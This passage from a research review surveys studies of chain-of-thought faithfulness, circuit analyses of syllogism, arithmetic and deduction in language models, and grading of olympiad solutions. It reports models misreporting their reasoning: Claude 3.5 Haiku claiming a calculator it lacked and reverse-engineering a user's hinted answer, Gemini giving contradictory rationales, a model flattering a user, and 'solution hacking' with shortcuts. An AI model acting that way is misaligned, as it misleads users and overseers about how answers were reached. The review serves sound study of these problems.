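A model may depend on some steps of a trace and not on others. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and scored the step by the percentage fall in the model's preference for the right answer over the best wrong one. A fall from 4 to 1 would score 75, and a rise from 4 to 6 would score −50.

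On school mathematics problems, the average scores were 97 for Llama, 96 for DeepSeek and 61 for Gemma. On logic puzzles about made-up categories, they were 21, 84 and −52. Gemma got 99% of these puzzles right and was more confident of the right answer after Ye and colleagues corrupted its reasoning. They conclude that it had worked out the answer beforehand and that the trace interfered. But the corruption in their published example changes "every" to "no", and a negative sentence might make a model more likely to answer "false" whatever the puzzle. If "false" was often the right answer, this may be a simpler explanation for Gemma's increased confidence.

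Ye and colleagues also report that a step's influence peaks 70–85% of the way through the trace and then declines, so that developers could safely cut the rest. In their detailed results, however, the peak ranges from 63% of the way through to the last step across the nine combinations of model and task, and in two of the nine there is no later decline. The traces had only 8 to 16 steps. The researchers also acknowledge that, because they deleted everything after the corrupted step, a low score could mean that the earlier steps were already enough to produce the answer.

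Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. The study found that 30–60% of the steps in some open reasoning models' traces had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics problems. Removing half of the steps barely lowered accuracy.

This could mean that much of the trace has no effect on the answer, or that the steps duplicate one another. If a model calculates a result and then checks it by another method, it can lose either calculation without changing its answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) proposes a score that allows for this. It measures how much a step changes the probability of the correct answer, first with the rest of the trace intact and then with the rest disrupted, and averages the two effects. Suppose the step raises the probability from 94% to 95% in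 the intact trace and from 10% to 60% in the disrupted one. The intact trace alone would suggest that the step has almost no effect, but its score is (0.01 + 0.50)/2 = 0.255.

### The effect of keeping only correct answers

Ye and colleagues analysed only traces that led to correct answers, so that they would not mistake a failure to solve the problem for a failure to use the trace. Pan and Pan (2026) show in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* that this can bias the result, because problems that a model gets right may differ from the others in the respect that the researchers want to measure.

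Pan and Pan used arithmetic problems in which each result feeds into the next, and gave the model three versions of each. Suppose *x* is 3 + 4, *y* is twice *x*, and the model must find *y*. The factual condition is the original problem, with the answer 14. The causal intervention changes an intermediate value, such as setting *x* to 9, so the answer should become 18. The placebo changes the problem without changing its meaning, so the answer should stay 14. A model that copied "14" from a hint in the prompt would pass the factual and placebo conditions but fail the intervention.

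The main run used GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems. The model answered 515 of the original problems correctly, and after the intervention it gave the right new answer to 299 of those (58.1%). It also gave the right new answer to 208 of the 485 problems it had originally got wrong (42.9%), for an overall rate of 50.7%. Keeping only the problems it had originally answered correctly therefore raised the estimate by 7.4 percentage points.

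In general, let *C* be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let *A* be 1 if the model responds correctly to the intervention. The estimate from correct answers is E[*AC*]/E[*C*], and the estimate from all answers is E[*A*]. Subtracting one from the other gives

bias = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1).

The bias equals the share of wrong answers multiplied by the difference between the two groups, here 0.485 × (58.1 − 42.9) ≈ 7.4 points. It is zero if the two groups respond equally well or if the model gets everything right. At 99% accuracy it cannot exceed one point, so it makes little difference to Ye and colleagues' results on the logic puzzles and school mathematics. It could matter on their third task, bracket matching, where Llama was right 64% of the time and DeepSeek 47%.

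The bias could arise in two ways. Hard problems may lower both accuracy and the response to the intervention, so keeping only correct answers selects easy problems. Alternatively, a model may sometimes use a shortcut. Suppose it works through the steps on half of the problems and always gets those right, and that a shortcut gives the right answer on a quarter of the problems in each half. The model then gets 62.5% of all problems right, and keeping only those raises the share it worked through from 50% to 80%.

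For GLM-5.3, differences in the number of operations accounted for about 43% of the bias. Pan and Pan detected no shortcut use in the main runs and could not explain the rest of the bias. The bias was also positive in the three other models that made errors, but statistically significant in only one.

Pan and Pan presented each condition as a separate problem, so they never edited the model's traces. Their experiment is more like *GSM-Symbolic*, which alters mathematics problems, than like the other experiments in this section. But the formula applies to any test that discards wrong answers, including one that edits traces.

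### Good-looking reasons for contradictory answers

A model would rarely encounter an edited trace in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, avoided this problem by asking pairs of ordinary questions without editing the traces. One question asked whether X was larger, later or further south than Y, and the other swapped X and Y, so if the answer to one is "yes", the answer to the other must be "no".

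Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, denied that the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, saying that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered "no" again, this time saying that the places were too far apart to compare meaningfully. It answered "no" to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times. Either trace might look reasonable on its own, but together they suggest that something other than the stated reasons affected the answer.

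Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 pairs of questions, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. By this measure, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These models date from 2024 and 2025.

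In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model gave different facts, such as two release dates for the same film, but otherwise kept the same argument. The order of the names might have changed which facts it retrieved. But in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts and changed only the argument, which a difference in retrieved facts cannot explain.

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for illogical steps in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive integers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for *n* = 2, found that it failed and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* above 1. The answer, *n* = 1, is correct, but one failed example doesn't rule out other solutions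 for *n* = 2, or any solutions for larger *n*. A valid proof for *n* ≥ 3 shows that *a*, *b* and *c* must all be even, so halving them gives a smaller solution. This is impossible because positive integers can't be halved forever. The case *n* = 2 needs a separate argument.

When the researchers showed this step to Claude in a new conversation, it judged the step invalid. Models trained to reason at length took such shortcuts less often than ordinary models from the same developers. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are more useful for finding reasons to distrust an answer than for certifying that it is right.

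### Whether the words need to mean anything

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, questions whether we should read traces as reasoning at all. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), his group trained transformers from scratch on problems with step-by-step traces in the style of a formal solver. Some models learned from correct traces and others from corrupted ones that had nothing to do with the problem. Both did much better than models trained on solutions alone, and their accuracy was similar. On unfamiliar types of problem, the models trained on corrupted traces did better than those trained on correct ones. Even the models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct solution.

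Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that traces are like the "mumblings" of someone trying to jog their memory. His working hypothesis is that a model retrieves something close to an answer from the patterns in its training data, and that the trace makes a good answer more likely to come up. Related words in the trace may help even if the text doesn't describe a process of reasoning. He does not deny that the models produce impressive results.

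One reply is that difficult problems require written steps as working memory, because a transformer can do only a fixed amount of computation per word. The addition experiment by Lanham and colleagues supports this, since models depended on the trace more when there were more numbers to add.

But a trace can serve as working memory without being readable. Quanta Magazine also describes a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots worked as well as a readable trace. Dots did not help Lanham and colleagues' model, so the result may depend on how a model was trained. Still, a model's computation can depend on a trace without using the meaning that people read in it.

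Edits can help settle this for a particular model and problem. If the trace in the television problem had only helped the model recall an answer, changing 24% to 20% might have made the answer less reliable, but that wouldn't explain why the model arrived at exactly 6%. The model evidently used the number's value. Rewording the trace also preserved its benefit, as we would expect if the meaning mattered. The corrupted-trace experiment shows that a model can learn to benefit from meaningless text, but another model could still use the meaning of a meaningful trace.

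Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses some of the earlier criticism of reasoning models because it concerned systems that are now obsolete. He told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's model was "reasoning like a human would" when it solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open problem in mathematics, in May 2026, and that anyone could read its chain of thought. But OpenAI had released only a rewritten summary, and outsiders cannot run these edits on a summary.

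### Training traces to predict other answers

The contradictory pairs suggest also testing whether a trace helps a reader predict how the model would answer a related question. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models on how their answers to related questions fit together, instead of judging each answer alone. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) apply a similar idea to traces.

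In their main experiment, they add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. A second model, the simulator, reads the question, the trace and the answer, and predicts what the first model would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to make its reliance on the cue clear. They then train the first model to make successful traces more likely and misleading ones less likely. A trace that attributes the answer to the cue when the cue had no influence also counts as misleading.

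In one example, a user asks whether she was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks she was not. Before training, gpt-oss-120b wrote that the offence was minor and answered "no". After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "yes", but that it would defer to her opinion, and it answered "no". The model flattered the user as readily as before, but its trace now showed that it was doing so.

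On a set of logical entailment problems, the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Simply asking models for faithful reasoning was much less effective. The training usually lowered accuracy on the problems by one or two points.

The gains were much smaller on more varied changes, such as asking about "least" instead of "most". The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points, and on two of the four datasets it rose because the model's answers had become more predictable, not because its traces had become more informative. Cues against an answer also remained difficult. In an experiment with Qwen3-235B, a score combining detection and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

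Hase and Potts found no transfer between training on cues and training on the more varied questions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) raises the related concern that training a model to do well on one measure of faithfulness may not improve it on others. A model trained to report that it followed a professor's hint might therefore still give the same answer when someone edits a step in its trace.

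## What interpretability finds inside models solving logic problems

Editing a trace can show that an answer depends on a step, but not how the model gets from the step to the answer. Interpretability researchers study this by measuring and changing the numbers a model computes between reading a prompt and choosing the next word. So far they have done this in detail for only a few simple kinds of problem, mostly in small models.

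### Patching, ablation and circuits

A transformer holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token of text and updates them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's activations separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so a lead of 2 makes one token e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other.

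Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose the clean prompt is "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and the logit for C is 3 higher than the logit for B. In a corrupted prompt, the second B becomes D, and the logit for C is 1 lower than the logit for B. Researchers rerun the corrupted prompt, overwriting one attention head's activations with those from the clean run. If the logit for C is now 2 higher than the logit for B, patching that head has restored (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 75% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs.

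Researchers can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run, which can give different results from copying clean activations into the corrupted run. If two heads perform the same function, restoring either one may bring back the right answer, but corrupting only one has little effect because the other still performs it.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, often by replacing its output with its average over many prompts. Researchers use it to test a proposed circuit, a small set of components that carries out a task. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) call a circuit necessary if ablating its heads lowers performance, and sufficient if the model does as well as before with every other head ablated. Both terms are weaker here than in logic, because a "sufficient" set of heads still has all the MLPs available, and an average over prompts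 with the same template preserves whatever those prompts have in common.

### How GPT-2 Medium completes a syllogism

Kim and colleagues studied GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters and 384 attention heads. They gave it the prompt "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with random capital letters in place of A, B and C, and counted its answer as correct if it gave C a higher logit than B for the next token. The model got 67% of these problems right. Random guessing between the two letters would get 50%.

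They corrupted the prompt in two ways. The first replaces the second B with a new letter, as in the example above, so the premises no longer share a term. Patching then shows which components respond to the shared term. The second replaces every letter, for example with "All F are G. All G are H", but they still score C against B. Because the structure stays intact, patching shows which components carry the identity of particular letters.

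Together, these experiments point to four stages:

1. Repetition: earlier in the prompt, B followed "A are", and heads in layers 9 to 12 copy B to the end of the prompt. On its own, this would make the model repeat the first premise.
2. Detection: four heads in layers 5 to 7 respond to the match between the second B and the first.
3. Suppression: a head in layer 11 uses this information at the position of C and writes a signal there that lowers the score of B. The researchers calculated this head's effect for all 26 letters and found that it lowers the score of whichever letter it attends to.
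4. Copying: heads in later layers copy C to the end of the prompt, and C overtakes B.

Removing the circuit's heads lowered performance steadily, and keeping only those heads restored it fully. Both results held when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, or "All ... are" with "Each ... is".

The circuit was also necessary for arguments in ordinary words. It was sufficient when the premises were true, as in "All men are humans; all humans are mortal", but not when they were false, as in "All pilots are people; all people are blond". Other heads must therefore contribute when the premises are false, and Kim and colleagues suspect that those heads carry beliefs from training. In another test, they changed only the subject of the argument, which should not affect the choice between the other two terms. The average score stayed the same for arguments written with letters but fell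 by 0.66 for those in ordinary words, where the change varied widely between prompts.

Kim and colleagues found similar suppression in larger versions of GPT-2, in two Pythia models and in Llama 3.2 1B. Having such a circuit does not guarantee correct answers, since Pythia-1B got only 30% of the letter problems right, while Llama 3.2 1B got them all right.

### Suppression without a test of validity

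Kim and colleagues conclude that language models learn reasoning mechanisms that are independent of content and transfer between forms of syllogism, but do not amount to abstract rules of logic. They describe the circuit as internal error correction, unlike the way an expert would solve a syllogism.

The task's design is another reason to doubt that the circuit performs inference. The model only has to choose between two terms, and "nothing follows" is never an option. It can succeed by ranking whichever term appears twice below the other, without checking whether the conclusion follows. In the original problem, the "wrong" completion, "All A are B", is also valid because it repeats the first premise. The task therefore measures a preference for a new conclusion over a repeated premise.

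Kim and colleagues also tested all 15 forms that are valid in modern logic, and the model's accuracy ranged from 4% to 84%. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which the model scored at least 60%, and they take this as evidence that the circuit transfers. It was sufficient for all five forms without a negation, but for none of the ten with one. However, in each of the five forms without a negation, completing the conclusion with the repeated term is also valid, so none of them tests whether the model can reject an invalid conclusion.

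Some of the 15 forms are the same argument in different words, because "some" and "no" premises keep their meaning when their two terms are swapped. The table compares three groups of equivalent forms, using Kim and colleagues' published accuracies.

| Premises | Conclusion to complete with C | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Some B are A; all B are C | Some A are ... | 84% |
| Some A are B; all B are C | Some A are ... | 43% |
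| All A are B; no B are C | No A are ... | 59% |
| All A are B; no C are B | No A are ... | 8% |
| Some B are A; no B are C | Some A are not ... | 53% |
| Some B are A; no C are B | Some A are not ... | 53% |
| Some A are B; no B are C | Some A are not ... | 18% |
| Some A are B; no C are B | Some A are not ... | 9% |

GPT-2 Medium's accuracy varied between rows of the same group, whereas a valid reasoner's would not. The repetition stage may explain the variation. If the first premise runs from A to B, copying it produces B, which is the wrong term. Across the 15 forms, accuracy averages 29% when the first premise starts with A and 53% when it starts with B. Given "All A are B; no C are B", the model preferred B in 92% of cases, even though "No A are B" contradicts the first premise if any A exists.

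The circuit does respond to whether the premises share a term, which validity depends on. However, the model's answers also change with differences in word order that don't affect validity. A better test would include premises such as "All A are B; all C are B" and let the model answer that nothing follows. B appears twice there too, and suppressing it would leave C, which gives an invalid conclusion.

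### Steering models away from belief

Researchers studying newer models have looked for the influence of belief in the activations as a whole. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over arguments it had called valid and subtracted the average over arguments it had called invalid. The difference is a direction, a list of numbers that researchers can add to the activations in later runs. They made a second direction from statements the model had called true or false.

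In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the directions for validity and truth had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The directions for two control tasks had similarities of −0.17 to 0.13 with the validity direction. Adding the truth direction could change a verdict from "invalid" to "valid". Models in which the validity and truth directions were more alike had larger content effects.

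The overlap can persist even when a model's answers show little bias, though. When the models wrote a trace first, the overlap remained, but Qwen3-14B's content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.014, on a scale where 1 would mean that belief alone decided the verdict. The directions also come from the last token before the verdict and control it only in late layers, so they may be better evidence of how a model represents an upcoming verdict than of how it reached that verdict.

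*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to reduce the bias. The researchers averaged a model's activations over arguments it had judged correctly and subtracted the average over those it had judged incorrectly. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations while it judged new arguments. The table gives results for prompts without examples. The last row is for a different method, which chooses the direction separately for each argument.

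| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 85.1% | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% | 89.9% | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8% | 92.6% | 17.5 | 4.0 |

Some of the improvement may come from correcting a model's general tendency to favor one answer, "valid" or "invalid". Half of this measure of the content effect compares accuracy on valid and invalid arguments, much as the SemEval score does. Steering in one direction generally raised accuracy on valid arguments, and steering in the opposite direction raised it on invalid ones. The best direction differed between models.

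No fixed steering setting helped Llama 3.2 3B, so the researchers compared each new argument's activations with those of labelled training arguments. If most of the closest matches were valid, they steered the model towards "valid"; otherwise, they steered it towards "invalid". The large gain shows that the activations contained useful information that the model's answers had not reflected. But the training and test arguments used the same forms, so the procedure may have worked mainly by matching each argument to labelled examples of its form.

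If the settings chosen for syllogisms corrected a model's logic, they should also help on other logic problems. On ProntoQA, a set of true-or-false deduction problems, they raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 49.6% to 53.6% and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 53.6% to 56.4%, but both models stayed close to chance. The same settings lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 62.2% to 52.2%.

### Exact answers from approximate parts

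Arithmetic is a useful comparison because researchers have traced it to single neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, chiefly Llama 3 8B, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer.

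Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce most of the effect. Many respond to simple numerical patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. Each neuron raises the score of 158 only slightly, but together they make it the most likely answer. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to patterns of this kind.

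Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on matching problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and by less on other problems. The drop was limited partly because each answer depends on several patterns. When the model made a mistake, it still had relevant neurons, but their combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker than usual. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than following a robust algorithm or memorising every sum. They found the same mechanism early in the training of another model, Pythia-6.9B.

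They acknowledge that people chose the pattern categories, and that the result may depend on how these models tokenize numbers. Llama 3 8B treats any whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits that the school method uses.

Approximate rules can together give an exact answer that none of them gives alone. If one rule places a sum between 88 and 97 and another gives its last digit as 5, the sum must be 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

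Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model's internal features affect one another and the output. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to a recognisable property, such as a number ending in 6. The graphs show roughly how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. One pathway produces an estimate near 92. Another combines the final 6 and the final 9 to get a final 5, much as people use a memorised addition table. The estimate and the final digit together give 95.

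The feature for 6 + 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. In one reference to the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year of publication from the volume number, 36, and the journal's founding date. When Anthropic's researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So although the feature is a table entry, it performs the same addition in texts on very different subjects.

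### The model's account of its method

Anthropic's researchers also asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the school method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is a correct way to get 95, but the attribution graph shows a different one. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add separately during training. Haiku gave its explanation after answering, so it is not a reasoning trace in the usual sense.

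In a second set of problems, Haiku wrote its trace before the answer. One problem required the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed Haiku using the square root of 64, as it had written in its trace. Another required the cosine of 23423, which Haiku cannot work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

The researchers then told Haiku that the user had worked through the cosine problem by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. It wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine and then multiplied it by 5, as if deriving the suggested answer. When the researchers suggested other answers, the trace changed to reach those instead. In the square root problem, Haiku reached the correct answer whatever they suggested.

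Changing the hint would have revealed its influence from the model's behaviour alone. The graph also shows how the hint led to the answer, through a division by 5 that the trace never mentions. Suppressing the features involved in this division made Haiku less likely to write 0.8, which supports the explanation. However, the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find, and their method does not show why the model attended to the hint. They regard these cases as a proof of concept.

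### Circuits for longer deductions

Other researchers have studied problems with several rules, some of them irrelevant. In one problem from *A Implies B* (2024), the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". A is true, B is false and D is true. The model is asked whether C is true and must write a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, "A is true".

The study identifies four groups of attention heads in Gemma 2 9B. The first locates the rule about C, the second moves this information to the end of the prompt, the third processes the facts, and the fourth selects A. Keeping 13 heads active and fixing all the others to activations from a prompt about E preserved 94% of the model's usual preference for the right first word. Removing the group that selects A made the model favour the answer to the question about E instead. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 27B have similar groups.

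This looks more like reasoning than GPT-2's circuit does, because the heads separate the relevant rule from the irrelevant one. But the detailed analysis of the two smaller models covers only "or" rules, which need just one true condition, whereas "A and B implies C" needs both. A model that looked for any true letter in the right rule would succeed with "or" and often fail with "and", and both smaller models were less accurate with "and".

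The 27-billion-parameter model handled both kinds of rule with 86% accuracy. It has additional attention heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". Patching in activations from a prompt with the other word strongly affected the model's answer, which is evidence that it responds to logical form. However, the study mainly explains how the model produces the first word of the proof, not the final verdict, which could be "undetermined".

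*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covered 11 kinds of logical rule, including the rules for negating "and" and "or". Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had to answer "true" or "false" without first writing a reasoning trace. The facts mattered mostly in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the prompt gave the expression before the facts, so it does not just follow the order of the text.

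The same stages appeared for every kind of rule. They show how the models organise the work, but they would look the same in a model that applied a rule correctly and one that applied the wrong rule in the same order.

Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of prompts with opposite answers where the model answered both correctly. Random guessing would do this on 25% of pairs. Mistral 7B did it on 35.1% when the facts came first, so a substantial part of what they analysed for Mistral may be lucky guesses. This is less of a concern for Qwen3-8B, where the figure was 75.4%. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to successful answers and say that failures may work differently.

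*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) examined how models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B choose steps over the course of a long trace, which neither earlier study did. The models followed a strict format, copied from worked examples, in which each step names the premises, the rule and the new fact. Within each step, they were least certain when choosing a premise, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule.

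To study the choice of rule, the researchers changed the condition of the rule in use so that the rule no longer applied, and gave its original content to another rule. This made the other rule the right choice. For each kind of decision, patching about 3% of the attention heads could restore most of the original choice. This is closer to a test of inference than the GPT-2 experiments, because the right choice depends on whether the known facts satisfy a rule's condition.

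Disabling these heads sharply reduced accuracy on ProntoQA and another set of deduction problems, while disabling the same number of random heads had little effect. The models could still write traces in the correct format, but the logic in them failed. A trace that lays out premises, rules and conclusions in order is therefore weak evidence that the heads responsible for the logic worked properly. These heads also contribute to other tasks, since disabling them somewhat reduced performance on a general knowledge test.

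Nguyen and colleagues built their own dataset and removed every problem whose question could not be settled from the facts and rules. Their study, like the study of GPT-2, does not show how a model recognises that no conclusion follows, which earlier models failed to do on syllogisms.

### When a circuit would count as a rule

Some philosophers count a process as inference only if the system's architecture contains the inference rule. Circuit studies seem well suited to checking this, but researchers have not agreed on what makes a circuit count as a rule.

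One possible criterion for valid inference is a clear division of labour among a model's components, which the four groups of attention heads in Gemma would meet. But *A Implies B* also describes three-layer models, trained only on its logic problems, that solved them almost perfectly although their components mixed the steps together. Gemma and Mistral made more mistakes despite their tidier mechanisms, so a circuit that is easier to understand is not necessarily more reliable.

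The absence of memorised or approximate parts is also a poor test of whether a mechanism is an algorithm. The school method of addition relies on a memorised table, and we still call it an algorithm. Whether a mechanism is a rule or a collection of heuristics can also depend on the level at which we describe it. Each neuron in Llama's arithmetic circuit is a heuristic, but a suitable combination of such neurons could be exact, although Llama's still makes mistakes.

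A more useful standard applies the working definition of valid inference to circuits. A circuit implements a rule over a range of problems if its output depends only on logical form, in the way the rule requires. GPT-2's circuit fails this standard on its own simple forms, since the answer changes when "Some A are B" becomes the equivalent "Some B are A". The "and" and "or" heads in Gemma 2 27B meet part of it, but only for one template. Applying the standard requires tests on many problems, so behavioural evidence is still needed even when the mechanism is known.

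Interpretability helps testers decide which problems to try, because a circuit can suggest shortcuts that nobody has thought to test for. Given its repetition stage, GPT-2 should make more errors when the first premise starts with A. Given its two pathways for addition, Haiku's wrong sums should often have the right last digit. Anyone can check these predictions without the model's activations, which outsiders can't access for most commercial models.

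The best-understood circuits come from the models that are worst at logic. Some 2025 models score perfectly on syllogisms, and Poddar and colleagues wondered whether this means that language models are becoming formal reasoning mechanisms. Studying GPT-2 Medium's circuit cannot settle this, because a model that gets every syllogistic form right must be doing something that GPT-2 Medium does not.

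## Grading every step: correct answers with invalid derivations

Anyone who knows the mathematics can check each step of a model's page-long olympiad solution, even though researchers cannot yet trace the circuits that produced it. Several groups have graded models' work this way since 2025 and found many correct answers with invalid derivations.

### Olympiad problems in 2025

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions by two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems with a definite final answer. Graduate students with competition experience checked the solutions in three rounds, with a different person each time. They called a solution sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. The last column of the table gives counts calculated from the published percentages.

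| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 (54%) |
| Art of Problem Solving, an online forum | 56 | 52 | 30 (58%) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| All | 146 | 117 (80.1%) | 58 (49.6%) |

Requiring every step to be correct is a strict standard. At 97% accuracy per step, only 54% of 20-step solutions would have no errors. Occasional slips might therefore explain some of the gap between correct answers and valid derivations, but they hardly explain why none of the 13 correct answers to the hardest problems had a valid derivation.

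Guo and colleagues also warn that flawed solutions may spread because developers train new models on the forum data set. They say 57.7% of the solutions in their sample are flawed, but their results table gives 57.7% as the share of right answers with sound reasoning, so the share with flaws is probably 42%.

*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) reported worse results and drew on the 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2009 to 2023. Seven evaluators, all former olympiad medallists or people with doctoral training, graded solutions by five models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. No model fully solved more than 3.8% of the problems. On problems with a definite answer, the models gave the right one 31–63% of the time, but at most 14% of a model's right answers came with a fully correct solution, and for three of the five models none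 did. The samples seem to be small. For at least three models, the published percentages cannot come from 455 solutions each but fit about a hundred, and the 14% could be as few as two out of 14.

For example, one problem asks for every function *f* such that *f*(*x*² − *y*²) = *x f*(*x*) − *y f*(*y*) for all real *x* and *y*. A model tries *f*(*x*) = *kx*, finds that it works and gives it as the answer. The answer is right, but the graders objected to solutions like this because they don't show that no other functions work. The missing part of the proof is short. Setting *y* = 0 gives *f*(*x*²) = *x f*(*x*), so the equation becomes *f*(*x*² − *y*²) = *f*(*x*²) − *f*(*y*²), which implies that *f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*). Working out *f*((*x* + 1)²) in two ways then gives *f*(*x*) = *x f*(1).

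Leaving out such a step can make a solution look better. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) ranks models by the quality of their proofs, and Gemini 3 Flash benefited when the ranking included solutions that reach the right answer without justifying it.

### Solution hacking

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied newer models and harder problems. They define a solution hack as a solution that reaches the right answer but, at an essential step, replaces the reasoning that the problem tests with a shortcut. A method counts as a shortcut if experts do not accept it as a way of using the ability that the problem tests. Experts can accept many methods besides the official solution.

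Graders ask whether the shortcut replaces the step that matters, whether it avoids the tested ability or just uses it differently, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer or shows only that a candidate answer fits some of the conditions. In one problem, the model had to find the longest tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It wrote down a formula that it described as known, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038.

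The researchers collected solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, using a prompt that did not mention shortcuts. The hardest problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions. The table gives the share of solutions that contained a hack.

| Models | Textbook problems | Competition problems | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models tested | 2.2% | 28.3% | 37.4% |
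| Strongest version in each family | 2.2% | 16.1% | 26.3% |

These rates cover all solutions, including those with wrong answers, although the definition requires a correct answer. The second row gives the fairer comparison because the weaker models did not attempt the textbook problems.

Among right answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest hack rate (8.2%) and GPT-4.1 the highest (44.1%). Ren and colleagues included GPT-4.1 as a deliberately weak reference, and it got only 10% of the problems right, so its rate is weak evidence about frontier models. The next highest rate was 28.8%, for DeepSeek-V3.2. Among models released in 2026, the rate was 11.0% for Kimi K3, 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

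Hacking usually became less common in newer versions of a model. On a shared set of problems, it fell from 49.5% of solutions for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

### How far to trust the judge

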